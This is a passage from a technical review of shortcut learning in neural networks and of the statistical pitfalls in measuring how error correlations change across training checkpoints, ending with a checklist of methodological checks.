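where $\lVert v_c \rVert$ and $\lVert v_s \rVert$ are the strengths of the two features in the input. The fractions are 0.5 for outline and 0.4 for darkness. If darkness has a squared strength of 2 and outline has 1, dark owls soon have a score of 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, and light owls have 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. A positive score means "owl", so the network is right about the dark owls and wrong about the light ones.

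The network's loss differs between dark and light owls even when the shortcut is too weak to cause errors. With a squared strength of 0.5 for darkness, the scores are 0.7 for dark owls and 0.3 for light ones, so the network classifies all the owls correctly but has a higher loss on the light ones. A difference in loss at an early checkpoint is therefore not enough to show that a shortcut dominates.

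Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a simple condition for early dominance:

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c,$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples on which the shortcut is right. At 90%, the shortcut has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature, and at 60%, more than five times. When the condition holds, the loss on counterexamples at first rises above 0.69, the loss of a network that gives both classes equal probability, while the loss on other examples falls below it. This is a more specific warning sign than a gap between the groups, but it applies only to the start of training.

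The second phase begins when the nearly linear network has reached its best fit and starts to learn more complex functions. The result now depends on how noisy each feature is relative to its strength, $R = \sigma / \lVert v \rVert$. Yang and colleagues proved that on examples where the shortcut is right, the core feature contributes at most about $\sqrt{2}\,R_s/R_c$ to the output, where $R_s$ is the ratio for the shortcut and $R_c$ is the ratio for the core feature. If $R_s$ is 0.1 and $R_c$ is 1, the limit is about 0.14, while the output should be 1 or −1. The proof assumes that counterexamples make up a smaller share of larger datasets, for example 100 out of 10,000 but only 1,000 out of a million.

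Yang and colleagues also argue, without proving it, that the shortcut then persists for the rest of training, because it already gives nearly the right output for most examples and the network can memorise the few that remain. For example, they found that a network trained on a nine-category subset of ImageNet had learned to associate green leaves with insects by the eighth epoch. Heat maps showed that it still responded to the leaves at the end of training.

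Yang and colleagues' best evidence comes from an intervention. They grouped the training examples by the network's early outputs, then trained a new network that saw the smaller groups more often. On Waterbirds, a set of images of land and water birds, mostly on matching backgrounds, they formed the groups at the second epoch. Accuracy on the worst-classified combination of bird and background rose from 62.6% to 91.6%. Grouping by early outputs had evidently separated out many of the examples that an ordinary network would end up misclassifying. However, researchers already knew that Waterbirds contained a shortcut, and Yang and colleagues used labelled groups to choose the epoch. The result doesn't show how often an early separation would be a false alarm.

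### A proof for XOR

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a two-layer network without treating it as linear. The inputs are strings of $d$ entries, each 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ (the XOR function), and neither entry alone predicts the label. The third entry is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of examples.

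They proved that the network relies almost completely on the shortcut after about as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. As $d$ grows, its accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the third entry matches the label and to 0% on examples where it doesn't. Both features grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut has a large head start. Once the network is confident about most examples, those examples contribute little to the gradient, and the XOR feature hardly grows.

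The theorem holds only if $\lambda$ is much smaller than $1/\log d$, so counterexamples must become rarer as the inputs get longer. It also covers only a fixed length of training, so the network might still learn XOR later. In simulations with a larger, constant $\lambda$, several of the network's ten hidden units learned XOR around step 500, while others kept the shortcut.

For a constant $\lambda$, LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a simplified model of a single unit. Its weight on the shortcut levels off at $\sqrt{\gamma}$, where $\gamma = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. Its weight on XOR starts at a small value $w_0$, grows exponentially at a rate $R$ and overtakes the shortcut at time $\tau$:

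$$R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma, \qquad \tau = \frac{\ln(\sqrt{\gamma}/w_0)}{R}.$$

The factor $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is the force per example from the owl calculation, 0.18 when a tenth of the examples are counterexamples. With $w_0 = 0.01$, the formulas give:

| Share of counterexamples | Growth rate of XOR | Time until XOR overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 13 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 59 |
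| 0.1% | 0.014 | 404 |

In this model XOR always eventually overtakes the shortcut, so what the finished network relies on depends on when training stops. If real networks behave the same way, an early correlation could reflect a fault that disappears with long training but remains in the finished model if training is short.

### Making a cue less reliable at the start

Another test for lasting influence is to change how well a shortcut works early in training, then give every network the same later training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They overlaid each CIFAR-10 photograph with one of ten textures, which matched the object's class with a set probability. At 10%, the texture carried no information about the class. In the next stage of training, the texture predicted the class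 very reliably for every network.

Park and colleagues tested the networks on pictures whose object and texture indicated different classes. The table gives the share of answers that followed the object and the share that followed the texture, averaged over two types of network and three seeds:

| Early match between texture and class | Before the second stage | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
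| 10% | object 31%, texture 7% | object 5%, texture 83% | object 0%, texture 100% |
| 50% | object 15%, texture 56% | object 1%, texture 98% | object 0%, texture 100% |
| 75% | object 9%, texture 75% | object 0%, texture 99% | object 0%, texture 100% |

The early data strongly affected what the networks relied on at first, but a single epoch of new data removed most of the difference. The effect lasted somewhat longer in a simpler task with handwritten digits. After one epoch of the second stage, a small network that had started with a 25% match still followed the digit's shape 63% of the time, compared with 13% for one that had started with 75%. Blurring or otherwise degrading the early pictures did not protect the networks if the texture still predicted the class.

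What a network relies on can also change while the features it computes stay the same. Park and colleagues froze several pretrained networks and fitted only a new output classifier to the textured photographs. Classifiers fitted to photographs with uninformative textures followed the object in 57% of the conflicting pictures, compared with 11% for those fitted to photographs whose textures always matched the class.

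These results count against the idea that the early stage determines what a network ends up relying on. But the second stage always rewarded the shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network that learned the texture first would stop relying on it if it later became unreliable.

### Grammatical errors that stay

In language models, the link between losses and short n-grams fades as training continues, but particular errors may persist after it has faded. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small model with the architecture of OPT, a 2022 language model from Meta, on 100 million words. They tested checkpoints up to step 30,800 on BLiMP, which covers 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, each with 1,000 pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence.

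For each kind of contrast, they subtracted the log of the ungrammatical sentences' total perplexity from the log of the grammatical sentences' total. A positive gap means that the model found the grammatical sentences harder to predict. They then averaged the gap over the first 30% of checkpoints and over the last 30%:

| Early preference | Late preference | Kinds of contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 34 |
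| Wrong | Right | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 |

In this table, every contrast that started out right stayed right, and 73% of those that started out wrong stayed wrong. The persistent errors include some contrasts about where a question word can appear, what "himself" can refer to, and where "ever" is allowed.

To find when each preference formed, Manna and colleagues used a change-point method called CUSUM. For every checkpoint, it computes

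$$C = \lvert m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}} \rvert,$$

where $m_{\text{before}}$ is the average gap up to and including that checkpoint and $m_{\text{after}}$ is the average over all later ones. The change point is the checkpoint with the largest value. For gaps of 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.4, the values are 0.27, 0.4 and 0.27, so the change comes after the second checkpoint. On average, the change came at around step 5,500 for the persistent errors, 7,400 for contrasts that were right throughout, and 20,400 for those corrected late. A second method put all three averages between 6,200 and 7,000, so the timing is uncertain. CUSUM also returns a change point for any series, including pure noise.

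Manna and colleagues propose that the model's errors persist when common word pairs favour the wrong sentence early in training. "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical, and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not. But "is about" is 649 times as common as "is irritating" in a large collection of American English, so a model that uses only neighbouring words will favour the wrong sentence. Of the 24 persistent errors, they set aside five because the sentences were poorly matched and five because the model barely favoured either sentence. They judged that word pairs explained 12 of the other 14. They made these judgements by hand, already knowing which sentence the model had favoured, and planned a test with a 2-gram model.

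Even if the explanation is right, the early errors may not have caused the late ones, because the same misleading word pairs are present throughout training and could produce both. Removing the pairs from only the first part of the training text would help to distinguish these possibilities, since the late errors should then become rarer only if the early stage matters.

The model may also have needed more training. It was less accurate overall than a 5-gram model and much less accurate than GPT-2. Manna and colleagues list a learning-rate warm-up of 32,000 steps, so the run apparently ended before the learning rate reached its full value. They used only one seed.

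The measure can also mislead because it adds up raw perplexities. Suppose the model gives 999 grammatical sentences a perplexity of 50 each and their ungrammatical partners 60 each, so it is right on all of them. If it then gives one more grammatical sentence a perplexity of 100,000 and its ungrammatical partner 1,000, the overall preference counts as wrong.

### A salmon that can fly

Some early errors disappear without any change in the data. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explained how this happens in deep linear networks, which multiply the input by two weight matrices in turn. Their networks learned which properties belong to which living things. The associations can be split into modes, each of which links a pattern of items with a pattern of properties. If $s$ is a mode's strength in the data, the network's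 version of it grows from a small starting value $a_0$ as

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0},$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. The curve stays nearly flat, rises quickly and levels off at $s$. The time this takes is roughly proportional to $1/s$, so the network learns strong modes first.

Consider a network that has to learn that canaries and salmon both move, that canaries fly and that salmon swim. These facts form two modes. The stronger, with $s = \sqrt{3}$, is what the two animals have in common on average, which is that they move and have a 50% chance each of flying and swimming. The weaker, with $s = 1$, is the difference between them. Once the network has learned both, the shared mode contributes 0.5 to the prediction that salmon fly and the difference contributes −0.5, which gives the correct answer, 0. For canaries both contributions are 0.5, which gives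 1. With $a_0 = 0.001$ and $\tau = 1$:

| Time | Shared mode learned | Difference learned | Prediction that salmon fly | Prediction that canaries fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 37% | 5% | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 95% | 29% | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The network's prediction for whether salmon can fly starts near the correct value of zero, climbs to about 0.35 and then falls back. Saxe and colleagues call such temporary errors illusory correlations. They occur because the quickest way to reduce the total error during training can temporarily make a few predictions worse. A network with only one weight matrix learns both modes at the same rate, so their contributions to the salmon prediction cancel throughout training.

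The early feature remains after the error disappears. The shared mode is still at full strength at the end of training, and the second mode cancels its effect on salmon. The two modes don't compete, because each accounts for a different part of the data and learning one doesn't slow the learning of the other. Darkness and outline do compete, because both predict the same label.

### When two features predict the same label

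Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied this kind of competition in *What shapes feature representations?*, using pictures of coloured, textured shapes. In untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks, colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on pictures in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was much easier to decode than shape when those two were paired, and shape was much easier to decode than texture. In parts of AlexNet, the harder-to-decode feature of the pair became even harder to decode than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly.

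The order before training therefore predicted the preference in both pairs, but guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. Decodability after training is also only indirect evidence of what the model relies on.

A second experiment measured reliance more directly. The inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones that contained an easy feature and a hard one based on XOR. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. To see how much a network relied on one feature, Hermann and Lampinen tested the network on data where the other feature was uninformative. Even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time, the networks relied on it more than on the hard one. The easy feature was again more decodable before training.

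This suggests that the untrained network may help predict which feature the finished network will rely on. An early error correlation could then predict that reliance even if the early errors don't influence it, because how easily a feature is learned affects both the correlation and the reliance.

### When a shortcut lasts

The most important condition for persistence seems to be a shortage of counterexamples. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, gave CIFAR-10 photographs coloured borders that matched the class with varying reliability, then tested the trained networks on photographs without borders:

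| Border matches the class | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

With ten classes, guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the networks that saw no counterexamples learned almost nothing useful about the objects. Truong and Truong's explanation for the pattern is less convincing than the pattern itself, because they assume in one place that shortcuts need larger parameters and in another that shortcuts need smaller ones.

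Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on artificial tasks in which they could set the difficulty of both the shortcut and the core feature. Simpler shortcuts delayed learning of the core feature more. Making the shortcut more reliable had little effect up to a threshold, beyond which the delay grew sharply.

Yet the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. They had an unlimited supply of new examples, so they could not rely on memorising the counterexamples, as Yang and colleagues think networks do with a fixed dataset. When Qiu and colleagues limited the data, the networks that were slower to learn the core feature also performed worse. Networks are therefore more likely to correct an early reliance on a shortcut when they see many new counterexamples and have enough time to learn from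 them.

A corrected network may still retain the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues could decode the shortcut after the networks had learned the core feature, and the shortcut's weights in the last layer remained stable, especially when it had been very reliable. Later training might therefore revive the shortcut quickly, although they did not test that.

Randomness in training can strengthen or weaken a network's reliance on the feature it learns first. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* studies networks that learn the colour of handwritten digits before their shape. It reports that adding random noise to the pictures strengthened the reliance on colour, even though the noise carried no information about the label. Training on smaller batches, which makes each step more random, weakened it. The paper's theoretical explanation assumes that separate parts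 of the network already handle colour and shape early in training.

Early errors are a poor guide to what the finished model relies on when a network learns a shortcut and the core feature at the same time. Qiu and colleagues built tasks in which each feature consists of steps of increasing difficulty, and the networks made progress on both together. Several methods for correcting shortcuts assume that the examples a network gets wrong early on are counterexamples to the shortcut, and these methods failed completely on one such task.

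## How measurement alone can make a correlation rise or fall

An error correlation can rise and fall during training even if the property affects errors in the same way throughout. The overall error rate changes, which is enough to change most measures of correlation. The amount of noise and the learning rate also change, and researchers often choose which properties and checkpoints to report after seeing the results.

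### When errors become rare

Suppose half of a test set is dark photographs and half is light ones, and the odds of an error are always four times as high on the dark ones. If the network misclassifies a share $p$ of the light photographs, its error rate on the dark ones is

$$p' = \frac{4p}{1 + 3p}.$$

For two groups of equal size, with $\bar{p}$ as the average of the two error rates, the phi coefficient simplifies to

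$$\phi = \frac{p' - p}{2\sqrt{\bar{p}(1 - \bar{p})}}.$$

As the network improves, the odds ratio stays at 4 while the other measures change:

| Error on light photographs | Error on dark photographs | Error gap (points) | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 31% | 21 | 0.26 |
| 1% | 4% | 3 | 0.09 |

Phi peaks at 0.33, when the error rates are one third and two thirds. Once errors are rare, $p'$ is about $4p$ and phi is roughly $0.95\sqrt{p}$, so reducing the error rate by a factor of 100 reduces phi by a factor of about 10. Someone who plotted only phi would see a correlation appear, peak and fade, although the effect of darkness on the odds of an error never changed.

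An odds ratio avoids this problem if the property multiplies the odds of an error by about the same factor at every checkpoint and the inputs are about equally difficult. It can be misleading when some inputs are much harder than others. Suppose the network misclassifies 1% of one half of the light photographs and 90% of the other half. If darkness quadruples the odds of an error in both halves, the error rates on the matching dark photographs are about 4% and 97%. The overall error rates are then 45.5% for light photographs and 50.6% for dark ones, an odds ratio of only 1.2. The odds ratio for a whole test set can therefore fall only because the network learns some inputs much sooner than others.

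Wrong labels and errors that even a perfect predictor would make also pull the odds ratio towards 1 late in training. If 2% of the labels in each group are wrong, the apparent odds ratio falls from 3.9 to 3.5 to 2.0 over the last three rows of the table. Odds ratios are also imprecise when errors are rare. With 500 photographs in each group, the 95% interval is about 3.0 to 5.3 in the second row and 1.4 to 11 in the last.

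Researchers can check for this by reporting both error rates and the odds ratio at every checkpoint, with margins of error. In the original example of dark and light photographs, the odds ratio fell from 2.7 to 1.3, so the lower overall error rate cannot explain the whole change.

### When almost every answer is wrong

The first row of the table shows the opposite problem, which affects the 2023 Pythia study of term frequency. Biderman and colleagues had models add or multiply two numbers, the first between 0 and 99 and the second between 1 and 50. For each first number, they averaged accuracy over all the second numbers and compared it with how often the first number had appeared in the training data up to the checkpoint being tested. For trivia questions, they counted the stretches of training text that contained all the important names in the question and answer.

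If a model gets everything wrong, its errors don't vary, so they cannot correlate with anything. If it gets 1% of the questions about common numbers right, its accuracy on rare numbers can be at most 1 percentage point lower, however much frequency matters. Models with fewer than a billion parameters did poorly on addition even late in training and with 16 worked examples in the prompt.

Biderman and colleagues concluded that the correlation between frequency and accuracy is "an emergent property in larger models". But models that get nearly everything wrong could not have shown much correlation. Frequency may have begun to matter only in larger models, or it may have affected the smaller ones too without producing many correct answers.

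For multiplication, the team also compared accuracy on the most frequent tenth of first numbers with accuracy on the least frequent tenth. The differences, in percentage points, were:

| Training step | 1 billion parameters, 4 examples | 2.8 billion, no examples | 2.8 billion, 4 examples | 12 billion, 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
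| 65,000 | 12.8 | 10.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 143,000 | 12.8 | 4.0 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

At the end of training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model has a gap of 66 points with four worked examples in the prompt and 4 points with none. The parameters and training data are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the prompt. The gap is probably small without examples because the model can then seldom multiply correctly. The timing of the change is also unclear. Biderman and colleagues place it after step 65,000, but with four examples both larger models already had gaps of about 30 points at step 39,000.

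A widening accuracy gap doesn't show that frequency matters more. The 12-billion-parameter model's first gap of 13.2 points could come from accuracies of 0.3% and 13.5%, and its last gap of 75.6 points from 12.2% and 87.8%. The odds ratio is about 52 for both pairs. Common numbers may also be easier to multiply, since many of them are small or round, like 2 and 10. And because counts and accuracy both rise during training, pooling the checkpoints would correlate two upward trends.

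Researchers can check for this problem by measuring the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If this probability is higher for common numbers in the small models too, the correlation already existed at that size and only became visible in accuracy in larger models. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) recommends continuous scores of this kind because they often separate models more reliably than accuracy does.

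### One yes or no per example

A training run shows only whether the network classified each test example correctly, and that result can depend on the random seed. In the 60,000 CIFAR-10 runs mentioned earlier, from *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023), average accuracy was 94.42%. But 36% of the networks classified one image correctly and 61% classified another correctly, so a single run's result on either image was close to a coin toss.

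Noise of this kind weakens correlations. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation that would recur if somebody repeated it. If the noise is independent of everything else,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_x \cdot \text{rel}_y},$$

where $\text{rel}_x$ is the reliability of the input property and $\text{rel}_y$ is the reliability of the errors. The formula holds because independent noise leaves the covariance unchanged but increases the variances that a correlation divides by.

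Jordan's figures make it possible to estimate the reliability of the errors. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that misclassify image $i$. With a mean error rate of 5.58%, the total variance of one run's yes-or-no results is $0.0558 \times 0.9442 = 0.0527$. The noise is the average of $\varepsilon_i(1 - \varepsilon_i)$, which works out at 0.021. The reliability is therefore

$$1 - \frac{0.021}{0.0527} \approx 0.60.$$

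If a perfectly measured property has a true correlation of 0.30 with an image's chance of error, the correlation measured in a single run will be about 0.23. Averaging the errors of five runs raises the reliability of the error measurement to 0.88 and the expected correlation to 0.28.

Constant noise would lower the whole trajectory by the same proportion, but reliability can change during training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of Pythia models trained with different seeds, at sizes up to 410 million parameters. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If the reliability of the errors matched these values, the measured correlation would fall from 0.33 to 0.28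 even if the true correlation stayed at 0.40. This is only a rough guide, because kappa measures whether the models chose the same answers, not whether those answers were right.

Small disturbances can also have much larger effects at one checkpoint than at another. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a tiny change to a small language model's parameters, then continued training the changed and unchanged versions on the same data. When they made the change at step 2,000, the most likely next token differed between the two versions 35.7% of the time after 200 more steps, although their losses were nearly equal. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, 28 of 200 answers differed, yet both versions scored 56.0%. When they made the same change at step 4,000, none of these answers differed.

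The measure of the input property can be noisy too. The peak correlation of 0.95 between rarity and surprisal in Pythia-70M is based on word counts from the model's own training data. With word frequencies from general English, *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* found a peak of 0.89.

The best check is to train with several seeds and estimate the reliability at each checkpoint from how well the runs agree. When that isn't feasible, averaging neighbouring checkpoints removes some of the noise. Heineman and colleagues found that accuracy on one science test varied over a range of 1.7 points in the last 30 checkpoints of billion-parameter models. They also found that benchmarks that varied more between checkpoints tended to vary more between seeds, so a single run gives some idea of how noisy a benchmark is.

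Language models add another source of noise if they choose their answers at random from their own probabilities. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through an example in which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The reliability of a single answer is then only one third. It rises to one half if researchers average two answers per question, and to two thirds with four. Using the probability of the right answer directly removes this noise, but not the differences between seeds.

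### Errors that move in blocks

Noise also determines how precise a correlation is, and a test set can contain much less independent evidence than its size suggests. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained several language models, including BERT, ten times each to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was stable on ordinary test sets, but on a set of numerical questions, the best and worst runs of the same model could differ by about ten points.

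The researchers split the variance of accuracy over $N$ examples into two parts. With $C_i$ equal to 1 if a run gets example $i$ right and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{Var}(\text{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \text{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j} \text{Cov}(C_i, C_j).$$

The first sum is the variance that would remain if errors were independent. The second grows when a run tends to get the same groups of examples right or wrong together. For BERT, the standard deviations, in percentage points, were:

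| Test set | Actual | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, an ordinary test set | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| HANS, sentences built from templates | 1.51 | 0.10 |
| Numerical questions | 3.76 | 0.33 |

The squared ratio of the two columns gives the factor by which these shared errors shrink the effective sample. For HANS it is about 230, so 10,000 examples estimate the training method's average accuracy about as precisely as 45 independent ones would. The cause seems to be similarity between examples, since models tended to get sentences from the same HANS template right or wrong together. If an input property differs between templates but not within them, a change in a run's predictions on one template can shift an error correlation sharply. Zhou and colleagues also saw large jumps in accuracy on the numerical questions between neighbouring checkpoints.

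Ordinary photographs are much less prone to this, at least late in training. In Jordan's fully trained networks, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.149 points, close to the 0.145 expected from independent errors. In separate runs of only four epochs, it was 0.56 points instead of the expected 0.22, so accuracy on the 10,000 test images varied as much as it would on about 1,500 images with independent errors. These short runs had their own learning-rate schedules and so aren't quite equivalent to early checkpoints of a long run, but they suggest that results from early in training may depend more on the seed than results from the end.

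Related questions cause similar problems in evaluations of newer language models. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, standard errors that allowed for the grouping were three times as large as the usual ones. To check for this, researchers can group the examples by template or passage when calculating uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this by resampling whole groups. When there are few groups, even these methods may give intervals that are too narrow, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model of the groups instead.

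### Properties that overlap

An input property that has no effect on errors can inherit a complete trajectory from one that does. Suppose surprisal depends on a word's rarity but not on its length, and that rare words tend to be longer. If the correlation between rarity and surprisal is 0.8 and the one between rarity and length is 0.6, length will have a correlation of $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ with surprisal. Partial correlation adjusts for rarity. Writing $L$ for length, $S$ for surprisal and $R$ for rarity,

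$$r_{LS \cdot R} = \frac{r_{LS} - r_{LR}\,r_{SR}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{LR}^2)(1 - r_{SR}^2)}} = \frac{0.48 - 0.6 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.36)(1 - 0.64)}} = 0.$$

If the correlation between rarity and surprisal later falls to 0.4, the one between length and surprisal will fall to 0.24. A researcher who looked only at length might conclude that long words had stopped causing the model's errors.

*The Frequency Confound* found a similar effect for metaphors, using people's ratings of how novel 15,155 metaphorical words were in their sentences. In Pythia-70M, the correlation between novelty and surprisal peaked at 0.62 after 128 training steps and later settled at 0.45. Over the same period, the correlation between rarity and surprisal fell from 0.95 to about 0.60, while the correlation between rarity and novelty stayed near 0.63. These figures give a partial correlation between novelty and surprisal,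 controlling for rarity, of only about 0.1 at both points, so nearly all of the drop from 0.62 to 0.45 comes from rarity.

As with the noisy 5-gram estimates, adjustment is incomplete if researchers measure the confounder badly. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with a simulation of 120 summer days in which heat increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. The raw correlation between sales and deaths was 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. The ratings captured only part of the effect of heat, and the rest still contributed to the correlation.

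In the word-length example, suppose the measure of rarity has a reliability of 0.64. Its correlations with surprisal and length shrink to 0.64 and 0.48, and the partial correlation between length and surprisal, controlling for measured rarity, is 0.26 instead of zero. If the true correlation between rarity and surprisal falls from 0.8 to 0.4 during training, the partial correlation falls to 0.10. The correlation for length therefore declines even after adjusting for rarity, although length never had any effect.

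A larger sample makes the mistake more likely, because researchers can detect the remaining spurious correlation with more confidence. If only the confounder is noisy, measuring it worse always leaves a larger spurious correlation. Westfall and Yarkoni reported that false positives were most common when reliability was moderate, but *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this pattern came from assuming that the confounder and the property of interest were equally noisy.

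A correlation that remains after adjusting for a confounder is probably spurious if it keeps shrinking as the measure of the confounder improves. Researchers can check this by adjusting with measures of different quality, such as word counts from a small sample and from the full training data. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that include the reliability of each measure.

### Splitting words by frequency

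A single coefficient also doesn't show which inputs caused it to change. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, divided the words of four collections of English text into fifths by frequency and tracked surprisal in each fifth as eight Pythia models trained. Up to step 256, the models mainly got better at frequent words, which strengthened the link between rarity and surprisal. They then improved on progressively rarer words, which largely explains why the link later weakened.

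Splitting the words by frequency also showed when model size began to matter. Until step 1,000, models of all sizes had similar surprisals. From step 2,000 onwards, larger models had lower surprisals, and by the end of training the difference was greatest for the rarest fifth of words.

Even the untrained models had their highest surprisals on the rarest words, though they had learned nothing about frequency. Their tokenizer splits many rare words into several tokens, and a word's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. If each token has a surprisal of about 15.6 bits at the start, a three-token word has about 47. This part of the correlation comes entirely from how researchers score words, and they can check for it by comparing only words with the same number of tokens.

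Oh and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why larger models' surprisals are worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. The rarest fifth of words accounted for most of this trend, because the larger models had become much better than people at predicting rare words. When Oh and colleagues limited the fully trained models to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens of context, surprisal on these words rose, and it rose more in larger models. So larger models predict rare words better partly because they use more context, which neither the overall correlation nor the split by frequency could have shown.

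### When the learning rate changes

The learning rate controls how far the parameters move at each training step, and most schedules lower it as training goes on. While it is high, the parameters keep shifting, so the network's answers may flip back and forth on inputs near the boundary between two answers. If dark photographs are more often near that boundary, lowering the learning rate will remove more errors on dark photographs than on light ones. The gap in errors between dark and light photographs will then shrink even if the network uses the same features as before.

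Jordan tested how the learning rate affects the variation between runs, with 1,000 full training runs at each setting. Raising the rate from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the standard deviation of test accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points. But the estimated variance of the networks' true accuracy, on all images of that kind rather than just the test set, rose about fivefold. The experiments did not measure the effect of changing the rate within a run.

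In a comparison of models of different sizes at the same step, an effect of the learning rate can also look like an effect of size. The smallest Pythia model's maximum learning rate was more than eight times the largest model's. In a preliminary version of the suite, the two largest models' learning rates also fell to zero, while the others' fell only to a tenth of their maximum. Biderman and colleagues retrained the models with a consistent schedule and confirmed that their findings did not change significantly.

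Researchers can check whether the learning rate explains a change in the correlation by copying several checkpoints and training each copy briefly while lowering the rate to zero. If the correlation fades across the original checkpoints but not across the copies, the learning rate is the more likely explanation. Comparing models at equal loss instead of equal steps helps separate the effect of model size from that of learning speed.

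### Many properties at many checkpoints

Testing 100 properties at each of Pythia's 154 checkpoints requires 15,400 tests. At the usual threshold of 5%, about 770 would be statistically significant even if none of the properties were related to errors. With 1,000 inputs, the strongest correlation among 100 such properties at a single checkpoint would typically be about 0.085.

These false positives can look convincing because errors at neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so a chance correlation can rise and fall smoothly. Reporting a property's correlation at its peak makes false positives more likely, because noise is likely to have increased the correlation there.

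In a related case, Jordan showed that selection can badly mislead. He split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves and looked for fully trained networks that did especially well on the first. The best quarter were only 0.02 points better than average on the second half, and the single best network was no better than average.

Standard corrections set a stricter threshold when there are more tests. In Holm's method, the smallest of $m$ p-values must be below $0.05/m$, the next below $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on until one fails. With 15,400 tests, the first threshold is about 0.000003. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results. *evalci* applies either correction to every comparison researchers ran, including those they might otherwise leave unreported.

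A shuffling test suits trajectories better because it accounts for the similarity between checkpoints. Researchers shuffle the property values among the inputs but keep each input's record of errors intact. After each shuffle, they recompute all the trajectories and note the highest peak. If they shuffle 1,000 times, a real peak should be higher than at least 950 of the peaks from shuffled data. When inputs are related, such as several questions about one passage, the shuffling has to take the groups into account.

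The final check is to choose properties using one half of the inputs and test them on the other half, preferably in a training run with a new seed.

### The checks in brief

- Report the error rate in each group as well as the odds ratio.
- If nearly every answer is right or nearly every answer is wrong, use the probability of the right answer.
- Train with several seeds, and compare reliability across checkpoints.
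- Group related test examples when calculating uncertainty.
- Adjust for overlapping properties with the best available measures, and see whether better measures shrink what remains.
- Plot errors separately for different ranges of the property.
- Repeat the comparison after lowering the learning rate on copies of the checkpoints.
- Correct for every test, and confirm the result on new inputs and a new seed.
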